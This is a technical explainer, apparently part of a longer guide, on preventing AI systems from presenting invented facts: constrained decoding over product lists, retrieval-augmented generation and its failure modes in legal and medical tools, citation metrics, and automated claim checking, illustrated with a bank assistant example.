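Marking the unverified parts too may not make readers rely less on a model's text. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that showed which claims in a model's answer had support in the source papers and which did not. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much when they edited it. Some found the interface cluttered, and the researchers had limited time, as bank customers usually do. Hiding an unverified figure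 works even if the reader ignores warnings.

None of these experiments measured whether marking code-verified text makes readers more likely to believe false text beside it. A bank could test this before launch by showing volunteers a genuine balance above an invented refund rule, marking the balance as verified for half of them, and comparing how many in each group question the rule. Until it has results, the bank should label the balance "from your account records" rather than put a tick beside the whole message.

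## Restricting the model to names and values that exist

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invented reference, whereas looking up references can only catch one afterward. Before choosing each token, the software removes every option that could not lead to a permitted output. If the permitted outputs are the names of a bank's real products, the model cannot name a product that doesn't exist, though it can still name the wrong one.

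### How constrained decoding works

The model computes its token probabilities as usual. A checker then finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The software draws one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats for the next token.

For a list of names, the checker usually follows a prefix tree, or trie, in which names that begin with the same tokens share a branch. For a simple pattern such as a date, a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, is enough. Nested text such as program code needs a grammar. Tokens often don't line up with the grammar's units, since one token may contain a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch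 as the main source of complexity in grammar-based checkers, so most builders are better off using an existing library.

Suppose the bank sells two savings accounts, coded S1 and S2, and a current account, C1. A customer asks which account includes travel insurance, and the right answer is C1. For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to S, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to T. After S, it assigns 0.8 to 9, 0.12 to 1 and 0.08 to 2. After C, it assigns 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 9.

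No code begins with T, so the checker removes T, which raises the probability of S to 0.6/0.9, or 67%, and of C to 33%. After S, the checker removes 9, which leaves 60% for 1 and 40% for 2. After C, only 1 remains.

| Code | Exists? | Model alone | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Yes | 7% | 40% |
| S2 | Yes | 5% | 27% |
| C1 | Yes | 27% | 33% |
| S9 | No | 48% | 0% |
| Any other | No | 13% | 0% |

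The model can no longer output the invented S9, which was its most likely answer, but the customer still gets the wrong account two times in three.

### Valid form and real content

Many products already use constrained decoding to control output format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a feature that makes a model follow a JSON schema, which sets the names and types of the fields in a data record. A schema can require a date, but it accepts any well-formed date, including an invented one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best result for correct values was 83.0% on text and 23.7% on audio.

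*LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) shows the difference even more clearly in an experiment on a search engine that Uber Eats is building. A model writes a whole page of results, using a short code for each restaurant, shop and menu item. When the researchers kept the grammar but removed the catalogue, the pages still had the right layout and all twenty stores, but none of the stores existed. Only about one in ten billion well-formed codes belongs to a real store or item.

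A constraint on content draws the permitted values from a source. Each type leaves a different error possible:

| Constraint | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A schema with a date field | Text that is not a date | An invented date |
| A closed list of products | A product that does not exist | The wrong product |
| Runs of words from a document | Wording that is not in the document | An irrelevant passage |
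| Paths through a database of facts | A fact that is not in the database | Facts that do not answer the question |

A JSON schema can also restrict a field to a closed list of values, known as an enum. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values in a schema. For a larger catalogue, a builder can run a model whose decoding they control, or have code narrow the list first, for example to the accounts the customer holds.

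The constraint often covers only part of the output. In the recommendation system from *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), it starts when the model writes a marker that opens an item name and stops when the name is complete. The model can write anything elsewhere, so an invented product could still appear there.

### From Wikipedia titles to paths between facts

GENRE, an influential early system that De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, identifies which Wikipedia article a name in a text refers to by writing the article's title. A prefix tree of all six million or so titles, which takes up about 600 megabytes, restricts the model to real titles. Across six test sets, GENRE's average F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 79.6 out of 100 without constraints, 85.1 when the model could write only real titles,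 and 88.8 when each name came with its own short list of candidates. Adding an article requires only adding its title to the tree, not retraining the model.

GENRE could also mark up the names in a whole document. Outside the titles, it could only copy the document's next token or mark the start or end of a name, so it could not alter the text.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from names to facts. It used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a link between two things, such as a person and a place of birth. For each question, code collects all the chains of one or two links that start from a person or thing in the question and puts them in a prefix tree. A small model, limited to this tree, writes ten chains and suggests an answer after each. A larger model then reads both and gives the final answer.

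When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model without the constraint correctly answered Mobile, Alabama, but cited an invented fact that he was born in Tampa. With the constraint, it cited the right birthplace. On CWQ, a set of complex questions, removing the constraint hardly changed the share of correct answers, but only 48.1% of those answers then had a chain that existed in the graph.

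With the constraint, every chain existed in the graph, but the system still gave no correct answer to about a quarter of the CWQ questions. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, points out that the constraint covers neither the suggested answers nor the final one. Even a correct answer may not follow from its chain. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife was, the system found her by following links from Ferguson to a child and from the child to the other parent. Both links are in the graph, but having a child together does not prove that two people are married.

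The models in these tests are old, so newer ones would probably answer more questions correctly, but the constraint would still cover only the chains. A later method in the survey, Decoding on Graph, updates the tree while the model writes instead of fixing it in advance. Even then, a chain can be valid but irrelevant to the question.

### Lists that depend on the customer and the moment

Large companies now use these constraints on catalogues that change constantly. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) describes one in use at YouTube that limits a recommendation model to 20 million recent videos. It adds 0.033 milliseconds to each step, or 0.25% of the model's running time.

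The Uber Eats constraint is more complicated because the permitted stores depend on the customer's location and on what is already on the page. When Fang and colleagues kept the catalogue but removed the data on delivery areas and menus, 99.7% of the stores on the page did not deliver to the customer. Each token took about five times as long with a straightforward version of the full constraint as with no constraint, and about 1.7 times as long with the fastest of their 36 versions.

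The bank's list should likewise contain only the accounts this customer can open today. If it includes a withdrawn account, the constraint will allow the model to recommend that account.

The guarantee also covers only the code that the model writes. In the Uber Eats catalogue, about ten similar menu items share each code, so the software that turns a code into an item has to choose one that the store sells. The researchers' check of the finished pages did not cover this step. The bank can avoid the problem by giving each account its own code.

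The model should not be able to extend the list by itself. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) describes an assistant that files its memories under labels from a prefix tree. When a conversation contains something new, the model writes a new label without constraint and the software adds it to the tree. That may be reasonable for organising notes, but in a product catalogue an invented name would become a permitted value.

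### How masking distorts the model's choice

In the bank example, the constraint also made the model more likely to choose the wrong real account. The model gave the three real codes a total probability of 39%, including 27% for C1, so C1's share among real codes was 27/39, or 69%. The constraint cut that share to 33%. The model had put most of its probability on S because of S9, and the software had already chosen S by the time the checker ruled out the 9.

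*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model writes five binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely each time. The permitted outputs are 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of these 17 strings should come up one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because it is the only permitted string that begins with 0.

The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unrestricted model would complete a permitted output after that token. In the bank example, that chance is 0.2 after S and 0.9 after C. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which restores C to 69%.

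Calculating this chance exactly is impractical for most grammars, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unconstrained outputs. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

If the list is short, code can have the model score every complete entry and pick the highest, so no estimate is needed. In the example, it would pick C1, at 27%, over S1, at 7%. GENRE's list was too long for this, so it used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial names, often about ten, and compares them by the model's original probabilities without scaling them up. Beam search can still discard the right name early. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves that when few entries are relevant,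 beam search can be perfect at finding the best one and still miss many of the other relevant ones.

### When the list is incomplete

Now suppose S9 is a real account that the bank launched yesterday, it is the one with travel insurance, and nobody has added it to the list. The model would have been right 48% of the time without the constraint, but the constraint makes it wrong every time.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured this effect in programming. They used a TypeScript checker that rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. In one task, a model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked the name, so the model completed "is" as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting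 program was valid TypeScript but gave wrong results.

Across six models, programs written without the checker usually passed more tests than those written with it. For Qwen-2.5-32B on the HumanEval benchmark, the pass rate was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it, at a temperature of 0.1.

A complete grammar had a better effect. For TOML, a simple language for configuration files, it raised the share of files that exactly matched the reference from 31.3% to 48.1% for a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The much stronger Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B stayed at 62.5% because it rarely made syntax errors even without the grammar. When the researchers removed only the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar, the stronger model's share of exact matches fell to 1.9%.

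Nearly all of those failures were runs that reached the time or length limit, and a system that fails closed would show nothing in those cases. A substitution like `isNaN` is more dangerous because the program finishes normally. If a bank forgets to list a new account, it should expect this kind of error, because the model will complete one of the listed codes instead.

### When nothing on the list fits

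Even a complete list may not contain an answer to the question. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it declined to characterise the reaction in 98% of trials. When it had to choose from a fixed list of moods in a form, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. It never invented one when the list included "insufficient evidence".

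The type of field also mattered. Given a customer-service ticket for an untranscribed call, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quotation was available. A closed list prevents invented names, but it also removes the model's usual way of reporting that information is missing.

Every closed list should therefore include "none of these", and every other field should accept an empty value. OpenAI requires the model to return every field in the schema, but lets developers allow `null` as a value. A model may still invent data when it has these options. All nine open models in Usman's main test invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials even when they could have chosen "insufficient evidence", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%.

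Requiring a minimum number of items causes a similar problem. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open models to list items from real documents that contained fewer than the form required. When the decoder enforced the minimum, the models padded 90.1% of the lists, and allowing "N/A" reduced this only to 51.0%. In a related test, the form stated a minimum of three but the decoder didn't enforce it. Given an email containing one request, a model listed the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as another. Restricting the model to words from the document would not have prevented this. Removing the minimum is a better remedy. Builders should also be careful with software that automatically sends a rejected form back to the model, since this raised one model's padding from 10.0% to 69.0%.

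When code can determine that there is no answer, the code should decide this, not the model. In the Uber Eats system, code checks before each new entry whether any permitted store or item remains. If none does, it prevents the model from starting the entry. The bank can do the same when a customer has no eligible accounts.

If there are eligible accounts but none suits the request, the builder can check the probabilities from before the masking. In the example, masking raised the probability of S1 from 7% to 40%, which makes the choice look much safer than it was. Code can withhold a choice whose original probability is below a threshold set from test data. The tests should include questions about accounts the bank has never offered, to see how often the assistant answers "none of these".

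## Writing prose from retrieved documents

Some questions need an explanation that no record or stored paragraph contains. A customer who asks how to avoid overdraft fees may need several rules from the tariff, applied to one kind of account. Staff can't write every such answer in advance, so the model has to write it. The usual way to ground the answer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model the question and the passages it found.

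With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model still generates the reply, so the design does not guarantee that the reply is free of fabricated data. But developers can reduce errors at each step, and most errors leave signs of which step caused them.

### From the document collection to the cited sentence

The operator chooses the documents and records the dates between which each one applies. If the collection contains an outdated version, the search may return it, because last year's tariff matches the question as closely as this year's. A current document can also describe an old rule. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI research tools for lawyers in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). One, Lexis+ AI, answered a test question about abortion with a standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a case that was still valid but described the old standard. Signs of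 this failure are an old date on the cited document or two passages that give different rules. Code can exclude expired documents before the search, but someone who knows the subject has to mark outdated rules in documents that are still in force.

Code then splits each document into passages, which can cut off an exception, as with the rule on student accounts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined research agents, which are programs that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. In two of these agents, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts from web pages had lost needed context. A passage that opens with "This does not apply", with nothing for "this" to refer to, is a sign of a bad split.

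A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A semantic search turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the passages closest to the question. Both methods find text that resembles the question, but that text may not answer it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A cited passage that shares words with the question but concerns something else is a sign that the right document is missing. Research agents miss many relevant papers this way. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared their searches with the papers that experts had cited, and the best agent in the main test found only 21% of those papers.

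Next, code puts the best passages into the prompt, each with a label, along with an instruction to answer only from them. The model may still answer from what it retains from training. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, found that ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge. Often the model gives no such warning, and the only sign is a sentence without a citation or a detail that appears in none of the passages.

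The model writes the answer and cites the passages by their labels. It may merge two passages wrongly, for example by joining the fee for personal accounts to the grace period for business accounts. A sentence with this error cites several passages that, even taken together, do not state what it claims. Hirsch and colleagues found content or citation errors in 0.9% of the sentences one agent wrote to summarise a single web page, and in 62.0% of the sentences another agent wrote to combine all the pages from a search. The two agents used different models, which may explain part of the gap.

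A real citation that does not support its sentence is the hardest failure to notice, because the error is visible only when someone compares the sentence with the source. For example, Westlaw's research tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* to support the opposite of what the court had decided.

### Measuring citation support

Researchers usually score cited prose with two numbers:

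citation recall = sentences that their citations support ÷ sentences that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose the bank's assistant receives three passages. Passage A states that an unarranged overdraft costs £15. Passage B states that the bank charges no fee for the first two days, except on student accounts. Passage C explains how to set up a low-balance alert in the app. The assistant writes five sentences:

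| Sentence | Citation | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unarranged overdraft costs £15. | A | Yes |
| There is no fee for the first two days, except on student accounts. | B | Yes |
| We refund the fee if you clear the overdraft within 24 hours. | A | No |
| You can set up a low-balance alert in the app. | C | Yes |
| Most customers with an alert avoid the fee. | None | No passage cited |

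All five sentences state facts, so each needs a citation. Citations support three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. The invented refund rule lowers both scores, while the uncited claim about most customers lowers only recall.

The scores depend on how strict the judge is, and the judge is often another language model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation as relevant if the passage supports some key points of the sentence. Passage A mentions the fee, so a judge following that rule might accept the citation for the refund, and precision would rise to 100%.

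Citation precision and recall don't measure whether a source is a good one. An answer that faithfully cites a withdrawn tariff could score 100% on both. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

### The legal tools sold as hallucination-free

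LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States, and both began selling RAG tools in late 2023. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool to nearly zero.

Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' tools between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions in advance so that they could not later choose questions to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, 30 were about simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer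 or gave a correct answer without a citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Nearly half of the complete answers Ask Practical Law AI gave were hallucinated. Its figure in the last column is close to Lexis+ AI's only because it gave so few complete answers. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it had no source for many questions.

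All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But among only the questions that each system answered, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, whereas reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the search had found relevant documents. Westlaw's answers also included rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and hides any that point to an overruled case. If so, it removes citations from the claims most likely to be wrong but leaves the claims in the answer.

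LexisNexis's promise was narrower than it sounded. A link can lead to a real case while the sentence beside it is false. Asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. (Such advertising may also bring legal consequences.)

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers encountered these errors in daily work. The percentages are also old, and LLRX (2026), a legal research website, points out that the study does not cover the companies' newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, both released in 2025.

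### What later legal tests found

In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 American legal questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Where the products gave an answer, the specialists scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialists scored six points higher on average than ChatGPT. Overall, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers who worked without AI scored 69%.

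These figures include partial credit, so the remaining 20% or so is not a hallucination rate. Suppliers could withdraw their products before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. The results therefore cannot show whether the tools Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by pairing each of two search methods with each of four models. They asked 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law and 168 about Luxembourg's civil law, then checked each claim in the answers against evidence. The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. On the data protection questions, 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim.

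The two rates are compatible because the answers were long, averaging about 18 claims each. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of lacking support, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one unsupported claim. A supplier can truthfully advertise the per-claim rate even though one reader in five receives an answer with an unsupported claim. Shorter answers would lower the per-answer rate even if the per-claim rate stayed the same.

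When only the search method changed, from keyword to semantic search, the share of GPT-5's answers on data protection that contained an unsupported claim rose from 20.1% to 36.2%. These figures are uncertain because the paper's stricter count, which should include only claims that the evidence contradicts, is sometimes higher than its count of all unsupported claims.

Courts now see lawyers' filings that cite real authorities for points those authorities do not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this error.

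### Search assistants, research agents and medical answers

Test results outside law vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public search assistants and research agents. *ReportBench* (2025) had two commercial agents write academic surveys and compared each cited statement with its source. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in reports that three open-source agents wrote for 20 research tasks. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

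| Test | System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Three search assistants | Accurate citations | 40–68% |
| *DeepTRACE* | GPT-5 research agent | Statements with support | 87.5% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research | Cited statements that match the source | 78.9% |
| *ReportBench* | Gemini Deep Research | Cited statements that match the source | 72.9% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q | Citation recall | 58.7% |
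| Hirsch and colleagues | MS-Agent | Citation recall | 28.5% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | TrajectoryKit | Citation recall | 7.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Statements with support | about 70% |

Low recall can mean missing citations or invented content. Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, and most of the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, hallucinations accounted for 95% of the errors, and the agent repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. The study used a language model as the judge, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

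The number of citations in a report is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were accurate.

Some tests overstate reliability because they assume that every cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by such systems were fabricated. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any address not recorded as retrieved in the agent's log. A product can run the same check before it displays an answer.

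Newer models still make many mistakes in references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues, in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of cardiology research, containing 8,050 references in total. GPT-5.5 got 11.5% of its references wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 29.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29.6%. Only 0.6% of the errors were wholly invented references. In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a valid number from the medical database PubMed that belonged to a different article. A builder can remove this mismatch by having code look up the number and display the title stored under it, as with quotations inserted by lookup. Readers would then see the wrong article's real title, which is much easier to notice.

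### Answers with and without retrieval

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4 with and without web search, and three other models without web access. The models without access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no addresses, but in nearly half of its responses the references did not support every statement.

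In the 2025 version, nearly half of the responses from GPT-4o with web search lacked full support, and across all seven models the share ranged from 50% to 90%. In this test, retrieval therefore solved the problem of citing nonexistent pages but still left many responses without full support. The model can copy a short address from the search results, or software can attach it, but support depends on the meaning of a whole sentence that the model composes.

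### Why a lower rate is not a guarantee

Retrieval makes the correct words more likely but does not check the finished sentence. The search can also fail before the model writes anything. The overall error rate is

P(error) = P(found) × P(error if found) + P(missing) × P(error if missing).

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model errs on 2% of those but on 40% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 5.8%. Halving the 2% with a better model lowers the overall rate only to 4.9%, while halving the number of missing passages with a better search lowers it to 3.9%. Even if the search always found the right passage, the model would still err on 2% of questions.

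A developer can estimate these four quantities by having people mark the correct passage for a few hundred test questions, then scoring the questions where the search found that passage separately from the rest. The results also show whether to spend money on the search or the model.

### What improves the answers

The most direct way to reduce missing and outdated passages is to narrow the search to sources that apply to the question. Code can restrict the bank's search to the current tariff for the customer's type of account. Narrowing the whole collection is riskier, as the refusals of Ask Practical Law AI showed. It also doesn't ensure better answers. In a *Nature Medicine* study, general models did better on medical questions than two tools that draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, disputes the study's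 methods.

Giving the model the original wording of its sources also seems to help. In AI-Q, one model normally takes notes and another writes the report from them. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the web pages, and on 50 tasks citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. In a separate trial, a one-line instruction not to use information without a citation had nearly the same effect on recall and raised precision to 91.0%. Neither change made the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors for recall were about four percentage points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

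A stricter version requires the model to choose a supporting quotation before it writes each factual sentence. Code then checks that the quotation is in the passage and rejects the sentence if it isn't. Invetech's small test suggests that asking for quotations may also improve the commentary around them. Some builders also add automatic claim checkers to test whether each sentence follows from its quotation.

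The prompt should also permit the model to reply that the sources do not answer the question. As with closed lists, permission alone is often not enough. Demir gave models 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each with five possible descriptions of what a cited case had decided. Every question included the option "none of these", which was correct for 1,670 excerpts because Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case. On those questions, six generative models still chose a description 38% to 86% of the time. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

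In the same test, Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong description in only 30% of those cases. But its caution also led it to reject 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while the generative models rejected fewer than 8% of them.

Code can make part of this decision, as it can when a customer has no eligible accounts. If the search finds no passage about refunds in the current tariff, code can display "The tariff has no rule on this" without calling the model. The model would still have to recognise a passage that mentions refunds but answers a different question.

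## Checking claims before the reader sees them

Retrieval makes errors rarer, but a draft can still contain a claim, such as a refund rule, that no retrieved passage supports. A builder can use software to check the draft before the reader sees it. The software splits the draft into claims, finds evidence for each one and checks whether the evidence supports it. It then releases the claim, has it corrected or blocks it. Corrections written by the model have to go through the same check because they are also generated text.

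Checkers differ mainly in their basis for judging a claim, which may be a stored fact, another model's reading of a source, agreement between repeated answers, or a formal derivation.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The bank assistant's reply "The £15 is an unarranged overdraft fee. We refund it if you clear the overdraft within 24 hours" contains two claims. Nobody can check the second sentence alone, because "it" refers to the fee in the first. The splitter has to rewrite the second sentence as "The bank refunds the unarranged overdraft fee if the customer clears the overdraft within 24 hours".

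Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a language model to turn answers into checkable claims in five steps. The model split each sentence into single statements, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored links of time, cause and comparison, added any background the claim took for granted, and revised the claim until it was concrete enough to check. Applied to 170 answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, this produced about 11 claims per answer. Human annotators judged that 9% of the claims could not be true or false, for example because they were opinions. The model can also introduce errors when it rewrites claims. If it drops "except on student accounts", the checker will judge a different claim from the one the reader sees.

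Splitting a passage before checking it helps because one wrong detail is easy to miss when the rest is mostly right. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's commercial checker on news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. The checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while a single model that read each summary as a whole caught 21. The checker was right about 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, and in eight of those the difference came from reading one sentence at a time.

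### Exact lookup in a fact base

The strictest check releases a claim only if a database already contains it. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built one for questions about rivers in the United States. Software turns each claim into a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Colorado River, passes through, Colorado". Code then looks for the triple in a knowledge graph of about 118,000 facts and applies a few rules, such as that a tributary must itself be a river. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the system replaces the whole reply with "I don't know".

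The system answered 89.1% of the questions correctly and gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not answer. Ordinary retrieval got 89.5% right but had no way to abstain.

The experiment produced no false answers largely because the code is designed to release only claims that are in the graph. Whether a released claim is true depends on the graph, and a language model had filled in about 15% of this graph's attributes. The experiment also assumed that the software extracts every claim perfectly. In practice, it could misread a sentence, look up the wrong triple and find a match. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test only once.

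Their scoring counts a refusal as correct whenever the graph lacks the claim, even if the claim is true. In the bank's case, a lookup would have blocked the invented refund rule, but it would also block a true statement about paying the fee from a savings account if nobody had entered that fact. It checks each triple separately, so it can't confirm a conclusion that combines several. Lookup therefore suits short lists of facts that the operator can keep complete, such as product features. (For figures, code can compare the typed number with its record at display.)

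### A second model as the judge

Most explanations don't fit into triples, so builders often have another model read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. The public test LLM-AggreFact measures how well this works on 29,320 human-labelled claims. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best published checker scored 79.45%, and Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51%.

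That system combines three commercial models, two fast ones that return probabilities and a slower general-purpose one. Hobbs and Hinson also measured each model separately, the general-purpose one on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| First fast model | 89% | 67% |
| Second fast model | 88% | 66% |
| General-purpose model | 80% | 80% |
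| Combined system | 82% | 77% |

All four missed at least a fifth of the unsupported claims. A builder can do better by releasing only the claims that are most clearly supported. When both fast models were confident that the source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims. Statistical methods can set the confidence threshold so that the error rate has a proven limit. Simple rules can also reject supported claims. One that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

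The ranking of the top checkers means little. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) traces most failures in its tests to faults in the human labels, and warns that a gap of less than five points between checkers may not reflect a real difference. It also found that models are very poor at recognising when sources conflict, so the bank should not rely on the checker to reconcile two versions of a tariff.

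How well a judge performs also depends on the material it receives. Niwa and colleagues tested six models on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given only the passage that settled the claim, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find that passage among as many as ten web pages.

Adding the question and the full answer to the prompt biased the judgments more. LLM-jp-4, an open model, then labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though the prompt told it to judge only the claim. The other three open models had the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had much less of it. A builder should therefore give the judge the claim and the passage but not the rest of the answer.

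Average accuracy can overstate how accurate a model is on the claims that matter most. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5's accuracy was 67% on direct answers and 77% on supplementary claims.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Some checkers need no source and look for signs of model uncertainty. One sign is high entropy in the token probabilities. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Pesaranghader and Li calculate an entropy of 0.90 for the Bank of Canada example, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It would be zero if one token had a probability of 1.

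Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the meanings of a model's answers. Software runs the same question through the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. If a company's profit rose according to four answers and fell according to one, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all five answers agree, it is zero, even if they are all wrong.

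In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. They calculated how often semantic entropy ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. The figure was 82% to 92% for errors that varied, but 36% to 54% for repeated errors, about what chance would give. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. The models tested are now old, but the weakness lies in the method, because it treats agreement between answers as a sign of truth.

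Asking a model how confident it is can be a worse way to detect fabrication than guessing. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that four small open models reported the most confidence when fabricating, contrary to the studies that Pesaranghader and Li cite. Token entropy was a better guide, except on citations, where the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones.

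These signals are more useful for deciding what to check first. Mason and Anand asked 200 questions, half of them designed to provoke fabrication, and assumed that an operator could verify 30% of the answers. Using entropy to choose which answers to verify raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Using answer length, which is trivial to measure, raised it to 87.6%.

### Translating the answer into logic

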